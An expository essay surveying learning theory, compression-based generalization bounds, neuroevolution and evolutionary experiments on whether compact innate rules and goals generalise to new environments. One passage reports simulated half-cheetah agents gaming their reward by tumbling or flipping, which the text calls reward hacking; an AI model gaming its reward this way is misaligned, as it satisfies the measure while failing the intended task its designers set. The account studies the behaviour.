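The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which one symbol stands for the polynomial that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 42, while the straight line takes a thousand. The Occam bound would still hold, as long as nobody designed the language after seeing the cases, and it would give the polynomial a much better guarantee than the line.

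The machinery of development determines which patterns a genome can encode in short rules, so short rules help in new environments only if those patterns are also common in the world. Evolution could have produced this match, since a developmental system that easily produced useful variants would have had an advantage. But nobody can infer the match from the size of the genome.

A method from machine learning suggests how to count the machinery. In *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (2024), a network reduces the data from a new task to a compact message, and a decoder builds a predictor from it. The decoder's complexity doesn't affect the bound, because the decoder doesn't change from task to task. Similarly, when measuring the complexity of a gene that sets, say, how strongly an animal fears heights, we need not include the complexity of the embryo. But development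 also evolved, partly in the same environments as the gene, so anyone applying the bound to a whole animal would have to include whatever information those environments added to its development.

### More parameters than data

In 2019 Zador explained overfitting in terms of the number of parameters, and noted that larger networks generally need more data. But many neural networks have more parameters than training examples and still generalise well. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, although the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. The number of parameters was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in generalisation.

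Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a learner doesn't need a strict limit on complexity if it prefers simple solutions. One of his examples is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. This approach works well on Zador's puzzle. Suppose a polynomial with powers up to x⁴ must fit 2, 4, 6 and 8 exactly, and the square of each coefficient is penalised ten times as heavily as that of the power below. The polynomial with the lowest total penalty then continues the sequence with 10.09. Its five adjustable coefficients would also have allowed it to predict 42, but the penalty keeps it close to a straight line.

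A small genome is like a ban on higher powers. Slow selection is more like Wilson's penalty, because it allows detail but takes many generations to add it. Wilson's argument therefore weakens the case that animals need a small genome to avoid overfitting. A penalty is also better than a ban because it lets detail build up where there is enough evidence for it.

How far a trained network can be compressed is a better measure of its complexity than its number of parameters. Wilson recommends putting the size of the compressed file into the Occam bound. He cites work by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues on a network that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs and has millions of parameters. They proved, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate on new photographs is no more than 16.6 per cent. A network that has memorised random labels compresses badly, so it gets no such guarantee.

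Researchers have since extended these bounds to large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The information stored in the models grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the upper bound on the gap between performance on training text and new text shrank as the models grew. The bounds were still loose. In a typical example, the bound allowed a gap of about 1.8 when the observed error was about 2, in the same units.

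*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter way to describe a trained model. A "student" model generates possible training texts, and a "teacher" model picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the untrained student can recreate its training from a record of these choices. The record is short when the two models agree, because the student is then likely to generate suitable texts. Larger students had shorter descriptions than smaller ones that performed equally well, even with about 100 times as many parameters.

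Qiu and colleagues applied the same method to a model trained repeatedly on one set of 100 million tokens. Its error on those tokens kept falling, but its description grew faster, and the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data. A lineage that spends thousands of generations in an unchanging environment may face a similar problem, since selection can keep adding detail without new evidence about other environments.

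It is still unclear why larger networks tend to find simpler solutions. One explanation Wilson discusses is that simple solutions occupy a larger share of the possible parameter settings as networks grow, so training is more likely to reach them. He also cites Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity. If so, the world has some of the structure that the no-free-lunch theorem shows is necessary for generalisation, at least in the kinds of data they studied.

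The same distinction between size and information applies to animals. The lungfish's huge genome needn't make its instincts more prone to overfitting, because repeated sequences add little to the genome's description length. The risk of overfitting depends on how much information selection has fitted to past environments, and on how many different environments that information came from.

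## Do compressed networks and evolved populations generalise better in experiments?

Researchers can't determine from learning theory whether compression helps in an unfamiliar environment, so they have tested this in artificial networks and simulated populations. With networks, they usually train on one task and then use the resulting weights as the starting point for another, a technique called transfer learning. To show that size is responsible for any improvement, an experiment would have to vary only the amount of compression.

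### From digits to clothes, and from photographs to house numbers

Shuvaev and colleagues first used the generated weights of their digit reader, compressed 322-fold, as the starting point for learning Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing in the same format as the digits. The network learned slightly more slowly than one with random starting weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

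This is surprising, because the compressed digit reader looked more general than the uncompressed one. Many of its neurons seemed to respond to stripes and edges, which occur in every kind of picture, while those in the uncompressed network seemed tuned to particular digits. The compressed network's weights also had fewer dimensions. The researchers suspect that the digit task is so easy that a network can solve it without learning anything about images in general. Compressing such a solution doesn't make it work for clothes.

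They then used the nine-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs as a starting point for reading photographed house numbers. Ordinary transfer, without compression, cut the training time from about 20 epochs (passes through the training images) to one. The compressed network learned just as fast, although it transferred 92 times fewer parameters. That figure comes from the paper's text, while the labels on its graph give the compression as 146-fold. Either way, a small genome held everything useful for the new task. But ordinary transfer already needed only one epoch, which left little room for compression to do better.

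Differences appeared when the researchers carried over only some of the layers and gave the others random weights:

| Layers carried over | Result with compressed weights |
|---|---|
| All nine | As fast as uncompressed weights |
| First only | 50% accuracy after 3.2 epochs, against 4.8 for uncompressed weights |
| First two | Faster than uncompressed weights |
| Last two | Slower than starting from random weights |

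On the original photographs, compression had given the network a head start but hadn't made it learn faster. The results for the first layer and the first two layers are therefore the best evidence in the paper that compression can also help a network learn something new, and chance is unlikely to explain them (p = 0.015 and p = 0.0005). Early layers detect simple features that many images share. The last layers combine these features into categories such as cats and aeroplanes, which are no use for reading numbers, and compression didn't change that. Shuvaev and colleagues see a parallel in animals, where neurons at the early stages of vision are similar across species and those at later stages are more specialised.

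Description size was not the only difference between the compressed and uncompressed weights. The compressed weights had also been through 500 cycles of training and regeneration, and a g-network tends to give similar weights to connections with similar labels. A stricter test would put another network through the same cycles with a g-network large enough to reproduce every weight. If that network transferred equally well, the small size of the genome wouldn't explain the transfer.

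### The cheetah that stopped tumbling

The simulated half-cheetah earns reward for moving forward and loses some for using force. Its network receives 17 numbers describing the body's position and movement, and sets the forces at six joints. After several thousand practice episodes, half-cheetahs with uncompressed networks sometimes ran normally, but more often they tumbled on their heads or flipped over and slid on their backs. These tricks can earn about as much reward as running. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and Shuvaev and colleagues regard it as a form of overfitting. Half-cheetahs with compressed networks ran normally from the first episode, and none learned to tumble or flip.

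The researchers then increased gravity by half. Both kinds of network did badly at first. The compressed ones improved within several hundred episodes, while the uncompressed ones took much longer because they had to unlearn tricks that didn't work in the stronger gravity.

This comes closer than the image tests to an animal in an unfamiliar environment, but the network was compressed only 4.9-fold, from 6,092 parameters to about 1,240, far less than the human mismatch of about 600,000-fold. The learning curves are based on only four training runs, and whether a run ends in tumbling may depend partly on luck. As with the photographs, the cycles of training and regeneration could have had an effect of their own. Each cycle replaces the weights with an approximation, and a tumbling gait that depends on precise weights might not survive this.

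The reward for moving forward was the same under both gravities, so the experiment concerns how an animal moves, not what it wants. It therefore supports Zador's claim about wiring more directly than any claim about values.

### Fewer dimensions, but no new task

Hamidi and colleagues found that a g-network can produce wiring with few dimensions in modular networks that keep track of a stream of 0s and 1s. They split each table of weights into simple patterns and counted how many they needed to rebuild it with 90 per cent fidelity. A table of random weights between two modules of 80 neurons needed about 40 patterns, while the tables that the g-network generated needed only three to seven, whatever the size of the modules. They interpret this as a regularising effect.

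However, these networks never had to transfer to a new task. In small modules, the generated wiring resisted random noise, but this doesn't show that it would transfer, because noise in the connections is more like an error in development than a change of environment. The noise test was also flawed because generated and directly trained networks received the same absolute amount of noise, although their weights differed in scale. If the generated weights were larger, the noise disturbed them proportionately less.

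### Fewer rules for learning

A genome can also specify how connections should change with experience. In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, the change in a connection depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins. One common version is

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(Axy+Bx+Cy+D)$$

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is that of the receiving neuron, and the other five numbers are inherited. If A is positive and the rest of the bracket is zero, the connection grows whenever both neurons are active.

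Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi evolved rules of this kind for a simulated car and a simulated four-legged walker. Each network started with random weights and had to learn its task using only the inherited rules. The walkers could also cope with leg damage that their ancestors had never experienced. But each connection had its own rule of five numbers, so the genome was larger than a list of the weights would have been. Palm, Najarro and Risi suspected that these rules were too specific. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020), they tested whether making connections share a small set of rules would improve generalisation.

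Walkers evolved on four bodies (one normal, two with a damaged front leg and one with longer back legs) and were then tested on a fifth with front legs 50 per cent longer. Walkers whose networks had a separate rule for every connection travelled an average distance of 364 on the new body, compared with 202 for those with fixed weights, though both results varied widely. When there was only one rule for every 128 connections, the walkers barely moved, even on the bodies they had evolved with. The car failed in the same way. With a different search method, the walkers with shared rules reached 555 on the normal body, still well short of the 928 for separate rules.

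The networks never learned the original task, so the experiment couldn't test whether few rules generalise better than many. It is stronger evidence against that way of searching for rules than against the hypothesis. Palm and colleagues think the search failed because it had to find the rules while also deciding which connections should use them. It is hard to improve a rule before knowing where it applies, and equally hard to assign rules that don't yet do anything useful.

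Palm and colleagues' design didn't shrink the genome either. For every connection, it stored a score for each rule. A network with 12,800 connections and 100 rules would need 1.28 million scores, while giving every connection its own rule would take only 64,000 numbers. They acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test the number of rules rather than the number of parameters.

In 2021, Pedersen and Risi avoided the problem by starting with a rule for every connection, then repeatedly merging similar rules and retraining the network. Palm and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of rules and improved performance in unseen environments.

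Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, reduced the genome itself. They gave each neuron its own numbers and calculated the rule for a connection by multiplying those of the neurons at either end. The first coefficient for the connection from neuron j to neuron i, for example, is

$$A_{ij}=a_i\,b_j$$

With four coefficients per rule, the connections from one group of 64 neurons to another need 16,384 numbers if every connection has its own rule, but only 512 if the rules come from the neurons. The whole network inherited 1,347 numbers.

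Wang and colleagues tested how well networks found their way through 2,048 unseen, randomly generated mazes of each size. The networks saw only the nearest squares and had eight attempts at each maze. One network had 1,347 inherited parameters and could change its connections throughout the attempts. Another, an LSTM, had over 20,000 and remembered through its activity instead of changing its connections. The LSTM did slightly better in the smallest mazes, but the first network did better in larger ones. The first network began each life with random connections and performed poorly at first, but it kept improving after the LSTM had levelled off. Its small genome therefore helped it in new mazes by supplying good rules for learning, even though its innate performance was poor.

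The small set of rules also did better than a separate rule for every connection. Wang and colleagues suggest that evolution may have more trouble searching a large set of parameters, or that the larger genome may have overfitted. The first explanation seems more likely, because every generation faced 12 new mazes. Over at least 15,000 generations, that is at least 180,000 mazes, which leaves little opportunity to memorise particular ones. If so, the small genome did better because evolution could improve it more easily, and its simplicity need not have helped it generalise.

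Networks with 707 or 809 inherited parameters did much worse, but they also had fewer neurons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a smaller genome from that of a smaller network. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of Pedersen and Risi's method with about as many parameters as their own. It did worse than theirs in the two smaller sizes of maze, but they merged the rules only once, whereas the original method merges them repeatedly. Genomes of similar size can therefore produce different results, depending on what they encode.

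### Evolving with goals that change

Natural selection can also overfit, by producing organisms that suit past environments but are hard to adapt to new ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) studied this in *Facilitated Variation* using simulated electronic circuits, which evolved through random changes to a string of bits. A circuit received four inputs, x, y, w and z, each 0 or 1. One goal was to output 1 if exactly one of x and y was 1, or if exactly one of w and z was 1. Every 20 generations, the researchers replaced part of the goal with a related condition, such as x and y being equal. Other populations evolved with a goal that never changed.

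Populations that had evolved with changing goals could often adapt to a familiar goal within a single generation, with only one or two mutations. Those from the constant environment took about a dozen times as many generations. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of both kinds of circuit and gave them a goal with a part new to both. Descendants of the circuits from changing environments took over in about 70 per cent of runs. When the goals were chosen at random, neither kind had an advantage. The circuits had adapted to the structure of their past goals, which helped only when new goals had the same structure.

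Parter and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in simulated RNA, a molecule that folds into loops and stems. Populations that had evolved with changing target shapes adapted faster to new combinations of familiar parts, but showed no significant advantage when one part was new.

The simulations didn't compress the genome, and the adaptable circuits usually had more components than the best circuit for a single goal. Their genomes stored information about past goals, including positions where one mutation could switch a whole module from one function to another. When the researchers stopped changing the goal and penalised circuits with more than ten components, this adaptability declined within a few tens of generations. They say even slight pressure for small circuits is enough to cause the decline, but in the runs they plot, each extra component lowered fitness by 0.2, more than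 getting three of the sixteen possible outputs wrong would.

### When a cost on connections helps

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) found that pressure for simplicity had the opposite effect. They simulated genes that switch each other on and off as an insect-like body develops. The body had four parts, such as antennae and forewings, and each environment favoured a particular combination of them. The full set contained eight combinations, but the population evolved in environments that favoured only three of them, switching every 20,000 generations. The researchers then started development from many random states and recorded which bodies resulted.

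At first, development evolved to produce all eight bodies better. It then kept improving on the three past bodies but got worse at the other five, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. Changing how often the environment switched didn't solve the problem. When it switched every two generations, the population settled on a compromise that matched none of the three past bodies, and when it switched every four million generations, the population retained only the first body.

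Too few examples can make independent parts look connected. Suppose antennae and forewings vary independently, so that they are both present or both absent in half of all environments. With only three environments, this can't happen in exactly half of them, so every pair of parts appears at least slightly related. Selection can turn this accidental relationship into a connection between the parts' genes.

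Kouvaris and colleagues added a cost for such connections. The fitness of a body P in an environment that favours body S was

$$f=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{P\cdot S}{N}\right)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}|b_{ij}|$$

where N is the number of traits, b_ij is the strength of the connection from one gene to another, and λ sets the cost. The product P·S is largest when every trait matches. In cells, such a cost could come from making the proteins that genes use to regulate each other.

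With λ between about 0.15 and 0.35, development produced all eight bodies, and the error on the full set fell to zero. The populations also adapted faster to the five environments they had never experienced. At λ = 0.4, the penalty on connections outweighed their benefit, and the evolved networks held no information about the environments.

The researchers also tried a cost based on the square of each connection's strength. This stopped performance on the full set from getting worse, but the networks still failed on one of the eight bodies. The first cost worked better because weakening a connection by a given amount saves the same however weak it already is, so selection can remove an accidental connection completely. Under the squared cost, the saving shrinks as the connection weakens, so weak connections can persist. Random variation in the environment helped less than either cost because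 it only delayed the overfitting.

This is the clearest case in which simplicity itself improved generalisation, because the researchers varied the strength of the penalty on connections and kept the rest of the simulation the same. Unlike a limit on genome size, the penalty left room in every simulated genome for all the connections, but encouraged evolution to leave many of them out. The researchers had also designed the environments so that the body parts varied independently. If forewings had been useful only with antennae, a link between the two would have been worth keeping.

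The two simulations applied pressure for simplicity under different conditions. Parter and colleagues applied it after the goal had stopped changing, when the smallest circuit for that goal did not have to be adaptable. Kouvaris and colleagues applied it while the environment kept switching, so only connections that were useful in every environment, rather than accidental ones, brought enough benefit to outweigh the penalty. Penalising complexity may therefore help only in a lineage that keeps facing varied conditions.

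### Populations that find the right complexity

In Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations, selection matched the complexity of types to that of their environment without any such penalty. Each type inherited a rule, with up to nine adjustable numbers, for responding to conditions such as temperature. They created 2,000 random types at each level of complexity and started every level with an equal share of the population. In each generation, all the types faced a new set of conditions, and those whose responses were closest to the ideal left more descendants.

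When the ideal response depended on five numbers, types with five numbers usually took over. The fittest type in any one generation generally had nine, but it was often a different type each time, because it happened to suit that generation's conditions and did worse in the next generation.

The levels were designed to differ only in their number of parameters, so this experiment isolates the effect of size better than most. But 2,000 random types cover the possible nine-parameter rules much more thinly than the five-parameter ones, and the simulation had no mutation to fill the gaps. With more types at each level, the winning complexity matched the environment more often. When neural networks replaced the simple linear rules, more complex environments still favoured more complex types, but the match was no longer exact. The results support an intermediate level of complexity that depends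 on the environment, and don't imply that the shortest rule is best.

Evolution can also favour generalists that are no simpler than specialists. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, explain why generalists are hard to evolve, using an example with four environmental features. The first always has strength 2. The second has strength 5 in one past environment, the third has strength 5 in another, and the fourth will have strength 5 in a future one. A specialist that relies equally on the second and third features scores about 3.5 in both past environments but zero in the future one. A generalist that relies on the first scores 2 in all three. Selection for average past performance will therefore favour the specialist.

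In their simulations, each individual in a population encountered one of many local environments at random, and its offspring could encounter others. Antibodies face a similar situation when they meet different versions of a virus. A specialist's fitness then varies greatly from one individual to another, which makes the composition of the population fluctuate more. The effective size of the population becomes roughly

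$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+V/f^2}$$

where N is the number of individuals, f is their average fitness and V is the average variance of fitness across local environments. If f is 1 and V is 0.25, a population of 128 fluctuates like one of about 102. A population of specialists is therefore more likely to drift towards another composition, while a population of generalists is more stable and tends to stay as it is.

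In a population of about 100, generalists became much more common than in a population where everyone experienced the average environment. The effect fades in very large populations, where chance matters less. Ferretti and colleagues scored each genotype by how far it relied on features that stayed the same, which should predict how well it would cope with a new environment, but they didn't test the winners in one. Every genotype had eight positions, and nothing in the simulation penalised complexity. The generalists spread because their fitness varied less from one local environment to another, so a population can come to rely on lasting features of its environment without any limit on the length of its genome.

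## Is it better to inherit goals than behaviours?

An inherited trait keeps working in a new environment if it depends on something that stays the same there, and an animal's needs usually change more slowly than its surroundings. A rat born with the rule "seek salt when your body runs short" can use it in any landscape, while "walk to that rock" is useless once rain has washed the salt away. But a rat with the first rule still has to learn where to find salt, and it may die before it learns.

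### A route and a reward

Imagine an animal whose den occupies one square of a five-by-five grid. One of the other 24 squares has food, which stays there throughout the animal's 100-day life. The animal can visit one square a day. One lineage inherits a route to the square where its ancestors found food, and follows it every day. Another inherits only a reward for eating. Its members search the squares in random order until they find food, then keep going back to it.

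If the food is still in the old place, the route-follower eats on all 100 days. The searcher takes 12.5 days on average to find it and eats on 88.5 days. If the food has moved, the route-follower never eats, while the searcher does as well as before. If the food has moved for a share p of families, route-followers eat on an average of 100(1 − p) days, so inheriting the reward is better when p is above 11.5 per cent.

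Now suppose that an animal starves unless it finds food within ten days. The searcher has a 10 in 24 chance of living that long, and if it does, it eats 95.5 meals on average. Its expected number of meals is

$$\frac{10}{24}\times 95.5\approx 40$$

so the food would have to move for more than 60 per cent of families before the reward was better. Dangerous learning can therefore favour a fixed behaviour even in a very changeable world. This calculation averages over families whose food moves independently. If it moved for the whole population at once, every route-follower would starve, and the lineage would end however well it had done before.

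The reward is also the same in every landscape, so its description doesn't grow with the number of landscapes. Picking out one of 24 squares takes about 4.6 bits, so separate routes for 100 landscapes would take about 460 bits, plus some way of telling the landscapes apart. The reward's description can be this short only because the animal has a brain that can search and remember, which the genome also has to build.

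### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats to dislike a metal lever. The lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared.

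The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt. The next day they presented the lever without salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. When their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water again.

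The rats had only ever known this taste as disgusting, so they couldn't have learned that it was now worth having. Nor could their ancestors have passed on a habit of approaching metal levers. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem contains an inborn rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. Training had linked the lever to salt in one of the brain's learned predictors. On his account, the predictor's output was the same before and after the injection, but the steering subsystem responded to it differently.

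In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, however, rats failed a similar test. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had already drunk sugar water while thirsty, did favour the lever. The first group apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty animal.

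Byrnes thinks the delay may explain the difference. The salt water arrived as the lever withdrew, but the sugar water came only after the rat walked to a dispenser and opened a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily events fade within seconds, so the thought of pressing the lever never triggered a signal to the steering subsystem that a drink was coming. In a related experiment, a change in hunger immediately affected how readily rats opened the flap to the food, but not how often they pressed the lever that gave access to it.

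An inborn goal can also motivate an animal without directing it to the right action. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water for one group of rats and a door to plain water for another. In each group, the door to the other liquid opened by itself just as often. When the rats became short of salt, the two groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes suspects that the rats had come to associate the whole cage with salt, so they grew excited and did whatever came to mind.

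He also considers that the rats in the first experiment may have learned the rule by occasionally eating slightly salty food while slightly short of salt, and generalising from that. This seems unlikely, since Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, note that laboratory diets contain so much salt that the animals almost never run short. But it remains possible, so the experiment is strong rather than conclusive evidence of an inborn goal.

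### Evolving a reward

Computer scientists have compared inherited goals and behaviours more directly. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks. One chose actions and could change through learning. The other rated the creature's situation, and its ratings served as the reward for learning. The creatures shared a grid with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Populations with both evolution and learning outlasted those with only one. In one long-lived population, selection at first preserved the genes for the goal, which rated plants as good, and later preserved those for the behaviour of walking towards plants.

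Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search for a good inborn goal into a mathematical problem, which they developed further with Jonathan Sorg in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). In simplified notation, the best reward function is

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\,[F(h_{r,e})]$$

where e is an environment drawn from those the lineage may meet, h is the life history of an animal that learns from reward r in that environment, and F is its fitness. The best reward depends on the learner as well as the environment. A reward for having grandchildren matches fitness closely but comes too late to teach an animal anything, so a reward for eating or exploring can lead to more grandchildren.

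Singh and colleagues found good rewards by trying every candidate, which limited them to simple ones such as a liking for certain objects. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used gradient descent instead. Their agents lived on small grids, and each began life with a random policy (a rule for choosing actions). Only the reward function passed from one lifetime to the next. In one world, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B was worth zero or less, and C was worth between 0 and 0.5, with each value fixed for a lifetime. The learned reward discouraged agents from visiting B and encouraged them to try both A and C, then keep returning to the better one.

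Zheng and colleagues compared these rewards with two methods, MAML and RL², that pass on a policy instead.

| What changed | Inherited reward | Inherited policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Slow start, but ended about level with RL² and ahead of MAML | Good from the beginning |
| Left and right swapped, up and down swapped | Still useful | Did poorly |
| Four diagonal moves added | Still useful | Could not be applied |
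| A different learning algorithm | Still useful | Could not be applied |

The reward still worked after these changes because it depended on where the agent ended up, not on which movement took it there. A policy of choosing the "left" action sends the agent the wrong way once that action moves it right.

These tests changed only the means of reaching a goal. The objects' values still came from the same ranges, so the tests didn't show what happens when the goal itself stops being useful. The experiment isn't evidence for compact goals either, because the reward function was a neural network that took the agent's whole history into account and could store a lot of detail about it. In another world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, and the learned reward began to discourage the agent from choosing its current favourite a few episodes before each swap. An agent that inherited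 this reward would presumably switch objects at the wrong time if the swaps came at different intervals.

One response is to let goals keep changing too. Bailey (2025) argues in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* that fixed rewards limit how far agents can adapt in complex worlds, and uses simulations to test an algorithm for updating rewards.

### What learning costs

In the table above, policies did best when nothing had changed, and the slow start of the agents that inherited rewards cost them nothing but score. A young animal can die during that time. Zador's comparison of a species born at 98 per cent of its adult performance with one born at 50 per cent, which needs a month to catch up, shows how large the cost could be. Suppose the daily risk of death is 4 per cent multiplied by how far the animal falls short of full performance. If both species improve steadily,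 the slower one falls short by an average of 25 per cent over the month. Its daily risk therefore averages 1 per cent, and

$$0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$$

of its young survive. In the other species nearly 99 per cent do. The adults of the slower species would need about a third more offspring to keep up, even without counting the longer time between generations. The slower species may still thrive, Zador adds, if learning takes it to a higher adult level than the other species reaches.

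Learning can also help to produce the inborn behaviour that replaces it, through the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. Downing's *Development and the Baldwin Effect* divides the effect into two phases. Learning first makes it easier for selection to find a useful behaviour. The behaviour then gradually becomes inborn, a process biologists call genetic assimilation.

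Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated the first phase in a 1987 simulation. Each creature had 20 switches, and only one of about a million possible settings was useful. Genes could fix a switch in the right or wrong position or leave it open, and each creature had 1,000 guesses in its lifetime at setting the open switches. A creature born with ten switches right and ten open had 1,024 combinations to try and a 62 per cent chance of success. With eleven right and nine open, its chance was 86 per cent. Without learning, selection would not favour a creature with eleven switches right over one with none.

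Assimilation is less certain. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation many switches stayed open, because creatures that learn quickly gain little from having the last few set at birth. Giles Mayley described the general problem in 1996. Learning hides flaws in inborn behaviour from selection, so assimilation happens only if learning has disadvantages large enough to outweigh this effect. Downing points to another obstacle. Assimilation works best if similar behaviours have similar genetic descriptions, but development complicates the relationship between genes and behaviour so much that this seems to hold only roughly.

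In *Relocating Nonlinearity*, Le (2026) found very little assimilation in experiments with genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Each program turned eight inputs, all +1 or −1, into one number. A separate learner then predicted the right answer from that number, and programs were selected by how well it did. The learner started afresh with every program, so offspring inherited nothing it had learned. Le also ran the search without a learner and repeated the experiment on other kinds of problem.

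One task was to give the product of the first four inputs. With a learner called a random forest, the accuracy of the best program's own output fell from 71 to 39 per cent over 100 generations, while accuracy after learning rose from 71 to 100 per cent. A program can succeed by adding the four inputs. The sum is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the right answers for these are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. The learner can easily memorise the answer for each sum. The sum is a poor answer by itself, but that doesn't matter if a learner always converts it into the right one.

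Inborn performance caught up with learned performance in only four of 63 combinations of problem and learner. Three of those four had no learner, so inborn and learned performance were the same by definition. The gap grew in 44 combinations. Learning still made the search easier, as the first phase of the Baldwin effect predicts. When the task was to multiply six inputs, 22 of 30 runs with a decision tree as the learner succeeded, compared with none of 30 without a learner.

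Learning carried no penalty in these experiments, because no program died while its learner was practising and selection depended only on the final result. Mayley's condition for assimilation therefore wasn't met. The results are compatible with Zador's argument, since a foal, unlike these programs, is in danger until it can stand. But they do suggest that safe, reliable learning can leave an animal less capable at birth than its ancestors were. The programs inherited a way of summarising the inputs that made learning easy, rather than goals. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) similarly describes brain evolution as a search for starting networks that learn well.

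### When each kind of inheritance should win

It is better to inherit a behaviour if the same response has worked for many generations and there is no time to practise. A mouse attacked by a hawk, for example, could be killed while experimenting with ways to escape. It is better to inherit a goal if the need stays the same but the means of meeting it vary, and if the young can survive their mistakes, perhaps because their parents feed them.

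An animal can also inherit both. On the five-by-five grid, suppose it first visits the square where its ancestors found food, then searches the others if it gets no reward there. With the ten-day limit on starvation, it can expect about 100 − 63p meals, compared with 100 − 100p for the route alone and 40 for the reward alone. The combination beats the route alone if the food ever moves. It also beats the reward alone as long as the old square is more likely to have food than any other square.

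## When do compact innate values fail outside the ancestral environment?

An animal with an inherited goal needs a way to recognise when it has reached that goal. Genes can't supply the concept of a fertile mate or a nourishing meal, so they supply cues, such as a colour or a sweet taste. An animal can respond to such simple cues almost anywhere, including in environments where they lead it to the wrong thing.

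Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* look for mates that are large, reddish-brown and bumpy. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and had small bumps on the glass. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes the researchers' account of a test in which they put four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers moved it. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

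Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, explain that such mistakes occur when a sudden environmental change breaks the link between a cue and the outcome it used to predict, but animals keep following the cue. The species can die out if too few animals survive while it adapts. Robertson, Rehage and Sih reviewed these traps in 2013, and National Geographic's report on the review (2013) included a photograph of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, distinguish severe traps, in which animals prefer the worse option, from equal-preference traps, in which they treat a good and a bad option alike.

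### Overfitting and underspecification

An overfitted rule contains details that used to go with success but no longer do, while an underspecified rule lacks a detail that matters only now. The beetles' rule is underspecified because it doesn't distinguish females from glass, which made no difference until people made bottles that looked like females.

One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether more experience of the same ancestral environment would have exposed the mistake. If a rodent lineage stores too much fat because of one run of harsh winters, a longer series of winters would correct it. But another million years without bottles would have left the rule "large, brown and bumpy" with a perfect record. "Large, brown, bumpy and alive" would have had the same record, so the longer rule would have brought no benefit. It would pay for itself only if

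$$q\,c>k$$

where q is the share of males that a look-alike fools, c is the fraction of his offspring that the mistake costs a male, and k is the cost of building the extra detector, also as a fraction of offspring. If k is 0.001 and c is 0.5, look-alikes have to fool more than one male in 500. Before there were bottles, q was zero. Gwynne also told Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that sperm is cheap, so males can afford an occasional mistake. That makes c small, and the extra detector even less likely to evolve.

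Pressure for short rules therefore reduces overfitting but makes underspecification more likely, because it also removes distinctions that haven't mattered yet. The bounds from learning theory don't rule out this failure, since they hold only when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Preferences without an upper limit

Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that exaggerated versions of a natural cue, now called supernormal stimuli, can provoke a stronger response than the cue itself. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* summarises the classic results. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's beak to get food, responded more strongly to a false beak with an enhanced spot than to a realistic one. Adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong colour.

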